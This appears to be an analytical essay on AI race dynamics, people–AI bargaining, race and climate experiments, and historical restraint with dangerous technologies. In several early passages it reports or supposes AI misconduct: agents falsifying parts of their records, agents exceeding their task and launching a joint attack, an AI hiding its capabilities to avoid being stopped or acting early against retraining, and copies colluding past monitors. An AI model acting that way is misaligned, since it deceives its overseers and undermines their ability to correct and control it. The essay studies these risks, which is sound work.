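The history of horses fits his argument. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though nobody was hostile to them. People, however, can vote, strike and influence the design of AI systems, whereas horses had no such influence over the machines that replaced them.

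An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to reduce harmful side effects such as pollution. It is unclear, though, what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without their resources. But an AI with open-ended goals, which more resources would always help it achieve, could harm people without violence by outbidding them for land and energy. Whether AI systems will have such goals therefore matters more here than whether they are hostile.

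### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

People and AI could both lose from a fight, even if their interests are opposed. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when war destroys things that both sides could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarizes his answer. Suppose a stronger side has an 80% chance of winning a dispute over 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The stronger side can expect 70 units from war and the weaker side 10, so any peaceful division that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 is better for both.

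*Private information* can prevent such a deal. Each side knows more about its own strength than the other does, and may gain by bluffing or hiding what it can do. If the weaker side believes its chance of winning is 60%, it expects 50 from war and rejects the 30 that the stronger side is willing to leave it.

People have some advantages here that generals lack, since they can copy an AI, test it thousands of times and read its records. But Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects serious misjudgements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and nobody has fought a war against AI before. Mohseni adds that even a well-aligned AI could gain by appearing weaker if people would stop any AI they found to be very capable. In that case, hiding its abilities would not prove that its goals are bad. Records can also mislead. Agents had falsified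 small parts of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the July incident. More intelligence may not solve the problem, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), because the reasons to hide information are strategic.

A second cause is a promise that nobody can enforce. Suppose people have an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 70 to them, while a deal next year would give them at most 30. The AI might promise to leave them 80 permanently, which would be better for both sides than fighting now, but it could break the promise once it was stronger. The declining side therefore has a reason to act early, as in a preventive war between states.

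People could act early by simply shutting down a system or halting its development, which may be far less destructive than a war. An AI may also face pressure to act early if it expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon.

Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities to slow the shift in power. He also worries that people and AIs would struggle to agree on limits once fighting began. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, such as penalties for breaking a promise, from "hard" ones that remove the option of breaking it. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power to encourage their subjects to invest, and an AI that needed people's output might do the same. Mohseni thinks people should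 arrange such commitments while they can still halt development, because a stronger AI could later dictate the terms or outwit whoever enforces them.

The third possible cause is *a stake that the two sides can't divide*. They can divide land, electricity and computing power, but the final say over whether an AI may be switched off is harder to divide. They could in theory draw lots for it, as states could for a holy city. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. A lottery would be better for both sides than war, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

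This bargaining theory applies only to AIs in a middle range of power. People can switch off a much weaker AI, and Goldstein excludes vastly stronger ones because they would have no reason to negotiate with people. During an intelligence explosion, bargaining might matter for only a few months.

### Where the comparison with humans fails

Conquerors have usually needed the people they conquered. A small Spanish force took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of many thousands of local allies, and the colony then lived off the labour of the survivors. An AI would also depend on people as long as they supplied its chips and repaired its power stations. If robots took over that work, there would be no close historical precedent.

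Critics of the power-seeking argument sometimes say that ambition is a product of human evolution, which AI systems don't share. Carlsmith answers that the argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on inherited ambition. He does accept a stronger version of the objection, which is that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to prevent power-seeking and may find it fairly easy. But AI systems also lack evolved sympathy, which sometimes restrains people even when they would benefit from cruelty.

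Training on human text may partly replace that inheritance. It gives language models detailed knowledge of fairness and compassion, but also of deception and conquest. Thorstad expects this broad training to make crude errors about goals less likely. That seems reasonable for mistakes that come from ignorance, but the agents at Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task.

AI systems also differ from powerful humans in speed. Computer chips switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. That doesn't mean an AI thinks ten million times as fast as a person, but its speed can leave people little time to respond. AI agents that had never worked together launched a joint attack about three days after their first shared message. Anything that required physical production would be slower, because it would depend on factories and laboratory experiments.

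Copies of one AI model can be more likely than humans to all join a conspiracy. If twenty officers decide independently whether to join a coup, and each has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is about 12%. For twenty copies that always decide alike, it would be 90%. But a safeguard that stops one copy may also stop the others.

Developers and users can also copy some versions of a model more than others. Mohseni considers a population in which systems that keep more resources spread faster. If aligned systems leave 10% of their resources to people, misaligned systems that leave nothing have an advantage unless penalties take at least 10% of their resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 30% of their resources impose an average penalty of 15%, which is enough. If the monitors catch only 30% of them, the average penalty falls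 to 9% and the misaligned systems spread. Monitors from the same population would also get worse at catching them as misalignment spread, so Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population.

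## How people behave in race and disaster experiments

Researchers can partly test in a laboratory whether real people behave as the race models predict. They can change one feature of a game, such as the chance of disaster, keep everything else the same and watch what players do. Nobody can do this with AI companies or governments, because there are few of them and each of their decisions has many causes.

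This control makes the experiments less realistic. The players are students or online workers who can win or lose only a few pounds or euros, and a disaster costs them a payment. They have no investors or voters to satisfy and no reason to fear for their lives. An experiment can therefore show that a mechanism exists, for example that people answer a rival's risky move with one of their own, but not how often a company or a state would do the same. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they would also make the prize more tempting, so we can't be sure whether the results overstate or understate the risks that companies and states would take.

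### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of online workers play two companies in a technology race. In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race takes nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players also earn up to 2.4 points per round, and an unsafe move always earns more than a safe one.

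The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who made three unsafe moves out of nine has a 20% chance of losing everything.

The table shows how many points a player can expect if both players make the same kind of move throughout, and what people did from the second round on.

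| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe moves by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10%, unsafe moves are better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a trust dilemma. If players can also copy each other's last move, the evolutionary model of Fernández Domingos and Han predicts that almost all moves will be unsafe at 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%.

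The 340 people who finished the experiment made about as many unsafe moves when the risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make them more careful. With 56% of moves unsafe, a winner in the 90% group would have about an even chance of losing everything. The model matches these results better if players copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random, but that mostly means the choices were noisy.

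The 10% group made more unsafe moves. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk at all, at least when they bear it alone and stand to lose a few pounds.

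A second advance prediction also failed. Each player chose one of several gambles before the race, and those who chose riskier gambles did not make more unsafe moves during it. If this holds outside the laboratory, putting cautious people in charge of AI companies would help less than one might hope. But a single choice between small gambles only crudely measures how cautious someone is.

A rival's last move did predict whether a player would make an unsafe one. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. That would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This fits the claim that one confident developer can draw a worried one into a race, but it doesn't prove that the rival's move was the cause, because both players' choices also depend on everything that happened earlier in their race.

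The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain. If both players had just moved safely, the one who was ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move next, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis included first-round choices. If a player had just moved unsafely, the player who was ahead tended to play slightly less safely. In a simpler analysis that combined all situations, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe moves, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han ran these analyses after their original predictions failed, and label them exploratory.

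The rules may also make an occasional unsafe move unusually attractive, because a lead of half a step is enough to win. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who always moves safely faces only a 10% risk and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A real company would rarely gain so much from one safety shortcut unless the race were extremely close.

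### The same race between language models

AI agents may one day make some of the decisions in such a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano made 17% of its moves unsafe, Claude Sonnet 5 made 22%, Claude Opus 5 made 33% and GPT-5.4-nano made 54%. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. People made 56% of their moves unsafe.

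The players behaved in very different ways that these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which fit the payoffs far better than people's behaviour did. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but responded little to its rival. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the next move from five facts about the race, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

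People also varied more. A computer analysis sorted the races into eleven typical patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. If many developers relied on the same model for advice, they might therefore all hold back or all race, whereas a group of people would have split.

The models' behavior depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behavior in this game may therefore reflect its prompt more than any lasting preference for safety, and a company that wanted reckless advice could probably get it by prompting the model to favor risk.

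It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22% of cases and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17%. Several of the seven models are far more capable and might have done much better.

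In races with three to five models, the share of unsafe moves showed no clear trend as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The prediction that more competitors mean more danger could still be right, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

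### Competitors who are behind

Sport and finance provide better evidence of how people behave when they fall behind, because the stakes are real. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied professional weightlifters in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012). Lifters announce the weight before they attempt it, so the researchers could see how much risk each one meant to take. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. This pattern closely resembles the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a hostile state that is slightly behind cuts corners and one that is hopelessly behind waits.

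Leaders can also take risks when a rival is close behind them. Matthew Bothner, Jeong-han Kang and Toby Stuart studied American stock car racing from 1990 to 2003 in *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (2007). Drivers were more likely to crash when the rivals just below them in the championship were close, and this mattered more than the chance to overtake those above. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives up safety to stay ahead of a close follower. Together, the two studies suggest that competitors become reckless when they are close to each other, whether they are ahead or behind.

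The evidence from investment funds is more mixed. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported in 1996 that fund managers who were behind at midyear increased their risk in the second half more than those who were ahead. Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis in 2001 with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele reported in 2009 that managers who were behind took more risk when their jobs were fairly safe but less when many managers were being fired, which may explain the mixed results.

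A lagging AI company may face the same choice. It has a reason to gamble if an accident would leave it little worse off than staying behind would, and a reason to be careful if regulators would close it down after a serious accident. But lifters, drivers and fund managers mostly endanger themselves, a few competitors or their clients' money, so these studies can't show whether a competitor would hold back to protect the rest of humanity.

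### When everybody loses together

In another kind of experiment, any disaster strikes the whole group, as in the models where an AI catastrophe harms every developer. Researchers designed these games with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), each student in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

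| Chance of loss if the group fails | Kept after paying a fair share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

So groups do respond to the size of a shared risk. Refusing to pay at a 10% chance of disaster was sensible in this game, because players would have had to give up €20 to avoid an expected loss of €4. The result doesn't show that people ignore a 10% chance of disaster in general. Someone who faces a 10% chance of extinction has far more to lose relative to the cost of prevention.

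The failures at 90% are more worrying because the game at that risk is a trust dilemma, in which every player would have gained from success. Half the groups still failed, mostly by a small amount. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) describes a repeat of the game in which players started with between €20 and €60, and those with less money bore a disproportionate share of the burden. AI companies also have very unequal resources, so they would have to agree to slow down and on how much each would give up.

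*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups in a similar game did better if players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects. Free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when the group fell behind its target. Communication could therefore help a group that can succeed without its most selfish members. Developers attempting an AI slowdown might not be such a group, since a single developer could cause a disaster that affects everyone.

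### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before it is too dangerous to build. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much it matters when people don't know the threshold, using 400 German students in groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips, everyone lost money in a catastrophe. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so nobody ended up owing money. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and announced how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

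| What the students knew | Average group pledge | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when students were uncertain about where the catastrophe would begin, but not when they were uncertain about how bad it would be. Uncertainty about the threshold turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If the group needs exactly 150 chips, each student's fair share costs €6, and anyone who withholds it causes everybody, including themselves, to lose €15. If the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage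 point. The chip costs its buyer €1 and gives each student 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the ordinary return. The buyer therefore loses 80 cents, even though the group as a whole gains €2.

When the threshold was certain, 98% of students contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, cooperation failed and about four in five contributed less than they had pledged. Some of them proposed high targets mainly to encourage others to pay. In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies publicly supported a slowdown that nobody could enforce. This experiment gives a reason to doubt such statements, even if each company would like a slowdown.

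Narrowing the uncertainty might partly solve the problem. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeds when the range is small and fails when it is large, with a sharp change at the dividing line. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, for example between 143 and 157. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not help, but narrowing it further to 14 could make cooperation succeed.

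Forecasters are nowhere near that precision about AI, and they can't even agree on the probabilities, which could make cooperation harder. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a working paper from a British climate research centre, reports that groups did especially badly when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) notes that other researchers found no significant difference. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists than when they face only gradual harm. Warnings about a point of no return may therefore help even if nobody can say where it is.

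Governments could set their own limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, to give everyone a clear target. But a developer who thought the real danger began far above it would still be tempted to exceed it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives instead, for example with trade restrictions against countries that stay outside an agreement. For AI, the penalty could be losing access to advanced chips. A country would then have a reason to comply even without knowing where the danger began, provided that enough suppliers took part.

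### Strategy games about AI

The experiments so far leave out diplomacy, espionage, public opinion and most of what governments do. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, includes much of this. Players act as leaders of states and AI companies, negotiate with each other and decide what to research, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri, draws lessons from 43 games over four years.

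Races in these games tended to make the world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes completely changed the course of a game.

These results agree with the race models, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the designers built the dangers of racing into the rules and the facilitators decided what happened when players took risks. A group that believed advanced AI would be easy to control could write a game in which racing usually ended well. The players' behaviour is more informative than the endings. In particular, people who had come to learn about the dangers of AI still found it hard to make agreements last. But the paper relies on facilitators' impressions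 rather than a controlled comparison, and players in a workshop may race because it makes a better game.

### What nobody has tested yet

All the players in the race experiment with human participants had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people act less safely. To test that, researchers would need a second group that played alone, with the same speeds and risks and a prize for reaching a certain distance. If people in that group also chose unsafe moves more than half the time, rivalry would explain much less of the unsafe behavior than the race models assume.

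These experiments also don't test how people respond to the risk of harming outsiders, the kind of harm that matters most for extreme outcomes. In the race, a setback harms only the winner, and in the climate games, it harms only the players. A researcher could easily add bystanders who lose their payment when a racer has a setback, and see whether players slow down for them.

Enmity would be almost as easy to study. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, players should be more careful when the loser gets 40% of the prize. Testing this would show whether companies could make a race safer by promising to share their profits. The models disagree about whether it is safer for rivals to see each other's progress, and the same game could settle that too. In the July experiment, players could always see their rival's position, last move and accumulated risk, so we don't know how they would have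 raced without that information.

Even a complete set of such experiments could not fully show how the people who run AI companies and governments would behave, because they are few, unusual and under pressures that no laboratory can reproduce. Researchers could learn a little more by inviting company employees and officials to play. Such people have taken part in role-playing games before, but a controlled experiment would show whether they race more or less than everyone else.

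## What the history of dangerous technologies shows about restraint

Over the past century, scientists, officials and generals have made choices comparable to those of players in laboratory games, but with thousands or even billions of lives at stake instead of a few pounds or euros. People who expect an AI race to end in disaster often point to the atomic bomb, while those who think a slowdown is possible point to technologies that hardly anyone has pursued, such as human cloning. There are plenty of examples of both kinds, so it matters which ones resemble the choice AI developers face.

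### When a past case is a fair comparison

Four questions help to judge how close the resemblance is:

1. Did the people who decided share the danger? A developer who causes human extinction dies too, whereas a factory owner who poisons a distant river may never notice.
2. Was the harm irreversible? People can change the rules after an ordinary accident, but not after extinction.
3. Did the deciders believe a rival was close? Their belief matters here, even if it was wrong.
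4. Could others check whether someone was holding back? If they couldn't, they had little reason to trust a promise.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which a single rival is enough to make developers reckless. The most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone, so a developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the danger. Unlike most race models, this one predicts that further rivals make developers less reckless, because a small advantage is then less likely to decide who wins.

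### Cases of recklessness

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat might fuse nuclei in the air or sea and start a reaction that would burn the whole planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler disliked the risk too.

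Calculations soon reassured most of the physicists. Three of them set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation, and deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. The losses were always larger, so "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

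Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy. In any one physical model the reaction either spreads or doesn't, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right model. Bomb designers sometimes got the physics wrong. One hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

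The difference matters because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A risk of three in a million means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, while the 1% that Polborn suggests as a more realistic estimate means 23 million. Physicists have since ruled the reaction out, and the people at Los Alamos investigated the danger before they went ahead. If they were reckless, it was because they accepted some risk for everyone based on a calculation that few people could check. Fear of a German bomb can't fully explain the decision, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

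In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons, and then greatly expanded its secret work on them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and studied anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued for more than a decade afterwards.

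The treaty had no inspectors. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. Soviet leaders were only partly exposed to the danger. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, but smallpox does, and an epidemic could have reached their own cities.

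Nuclear weapons have also come close to exploding by accident. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at a US weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The air force kept armed bombers in the air for another seven years, until a crash in Greenland scattered plutonium over the ice. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be certain.

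Neither government wanted an accidental war, but both accepted the risk of one because they feared that a slower response would let the enemy destroy their weapons first. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but couldn't tell how quickly the other was prepared to launch.

The last case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, involved no enemy. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches, but it lost two in 135 flights.

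The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Hot gas had already damaged seals on earlier flights, and managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable. But there had been only 24 earlier shuttle flights. If each had a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed, so their success was little evidence that the damage was acceptable.

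### Cases of restraint

Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe kept large stocks but hardly used gas on the battlefield. A 1925 treaty had banned its use, and each side expected the other to retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly thought the Allies had them too. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against them.

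This restraint didn't extend to people who couldn't retaliate. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and the Nazis murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Moral disgust therefore can't explain why Germany held back on the battlefield. Like nuclear deterrence, deterrence with gas is an imperfect model for AI, because both sides could own gas without using it.

Biologists restrained themselves in peacetime. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, DNA that combines genes from different species, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. The pause required little sacrifice, since it lasted only months and affected few laboratories.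 A scientist who broke it would also have had trouble publishing the results. Genentech, the first company founded to sell products of the method, didn't exist until 1976, so there were few investors to resist.

Scottish scientists announced the birth of a cloned sheep in 1997, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries avoided human cloning and genetic modification without any explicit agreement. China even imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But the temptation to clone humans may have been small, because a clone starts life as a baby and a country would have to wait decades to benefit.

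AI Impacts has looked for cases where the temptation was larger. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a *resisted technological temptation* as a case where an actor could expect to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect the actor. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three candidates. The figures in the table come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are estimates to the nearest power of ten.

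| Technology | Value forgone | What held people back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests became national movements, which led to bans and costly rules |
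| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics committees were unwilling to approve them |

These cases suggest how restraint can survive when a lot of money is at stake. Regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong, but they get little credit when it goes well and hardly any blame for benefits that never arrive. Social norms also encourage restraint, since a drug company that infected volunteers without permission might not have survived the scandal. Norms can change quickly, though. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

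### Which features separate the two groups

The table scores each case on the four questions. The score on the fourth depends on whether others could have noticed a breach in time to respond.

| Case | Deciders shared the danger | Harm irreversible | Rival believed close | Restraint could be checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Recklessness* | | | | |
| First atomic test | Yes | Yes | In 1942, but not by July 1945 | No |
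| Soviet biological weapons | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons on alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Challenger | No | Only for the crew | No | Yes |
| *Restraint* | | | | |
| Gas in Europe | Yes | Only for the victims | Yes | Yes |
| Asilomar | Partly | Possibly | Only other laboratories | Mostly |
| Human cloning | No | Only for the child | Hardly | Partly |
| Geoengineering | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
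| Nuclear power | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Vaccine trials | No | Only for volunteers | Other vaccine makers | Yes |
| *Race to superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Whether decision-makers shared the danger is a surprisingly poor guide to which group a case belongs in. Governments kept nuclear weapons on alert even though they would have suffered in a nuclear war, while ethics committees stopped vaccine trials that posed no danger to their own members. Irreversibility doesn't explain restraint either, since the worst possible harms are in the first group.

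Restraint has depended most on whether others could see a breach and respond in time. A rival makes restraint harder, but both sides held back from using gas because its victims would have known at once and could have retaliated within days. Under the treaty on biological weapons, a country that cheated could hope to go undetected for years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar test to an AI agreement between the United States and China, which holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

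Suppose a secret project needs nine months to gain a decisive lead. If the other country takes three months to discover it and four to catch up, the agreement can hold. If better chips and algorithms cut the nine months to five, it can't, even though the inspectors are as good as before. (These figures are invented.)

Challenger is the exception, because anyone could see whether NASA postponed a launch. The people under pressure to keep to the schedule also decided whether it was safe to launch. It therefore also helps if someone who gains nothing from going ahead has the power to say no. The ethics committees had that power, unlike the engineers at the booster company.

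AI does badly on the second feature, since developers mostly judge their own models, and people dispute how well it does on the first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that outsiders can observe nuclear facilities, whereas military and civilian AI are often identical. Inspectors would therefore have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is somewhat more hopeful, because the most advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. But he also worries about secret violations and about countries that never join an agreement.

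All this rests on ten cases and on scores that other people might assign differently. Maas keeps a much longer list of candidate cases, with his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to AGI. Historians could test whether the dividing line holds by examining those cases without knowing which pattern to look for.

### "People have always raced"

The pessimistic inference has three premises and a conclusion:

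1. When a technology promised great power, people built it despite the danger.
2. Superintelligence promises great power.
3. The danger of superintelligence will not restrain people more than earlier dangers did.
4. Somebody will therefore build it despite the danger.

The first premise is false as a general rule. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never went beyond the design stage. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such decisions are because they remember the weapons that exist and pay little attention to the others.

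The conclusion can still hold without the first premise, though, because it needs only one builder, as with the unilateralist's curse. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, about a quarter of the states on Maas's list. AI Impacts similarly argues that two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so reducing their number helps, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

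Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons could also rely on a powerful ally to protect them. A country might not trust an ally that had a superintelligence in the same way, especially if it doubted that the ally could control the system.

The third premise is uncertain because nobody has faced a danger quite like this one. Compton's first reaction suggests that a real prospect of extinction can outweigh even the fear of losing a war. He went ahead once he believed the risk was tiny. AI developers who believe the risk from their own systems is tiny will go ahead too, even if they are wrong.

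Pessimists can also cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat this failure as a warning. One of the studies it reviews concludes that rivals can't be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China might object in the same way to a pause that froze an American lead. That would be a reason to offer better terms, and the failure of one unequal offer is weak evidence that every offer would fail.

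### "People have often held back"

Katja Grace draws a more hopeful inference, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People have slowed or avoided many valuable technologies because of concerns about safety or ethics.
2. They often did so without a world government or a treaty that included everyone.
3. The economic forces that drive technology are therefore weaker than people commonly think.
4. So slowing down AI would be neither radical nor obviously hopeless.

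Her examples for the first premise include nuclear energy, genetically modified food and much of medical research. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. For the third premise, she adds that even technologies that nobody opposes can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

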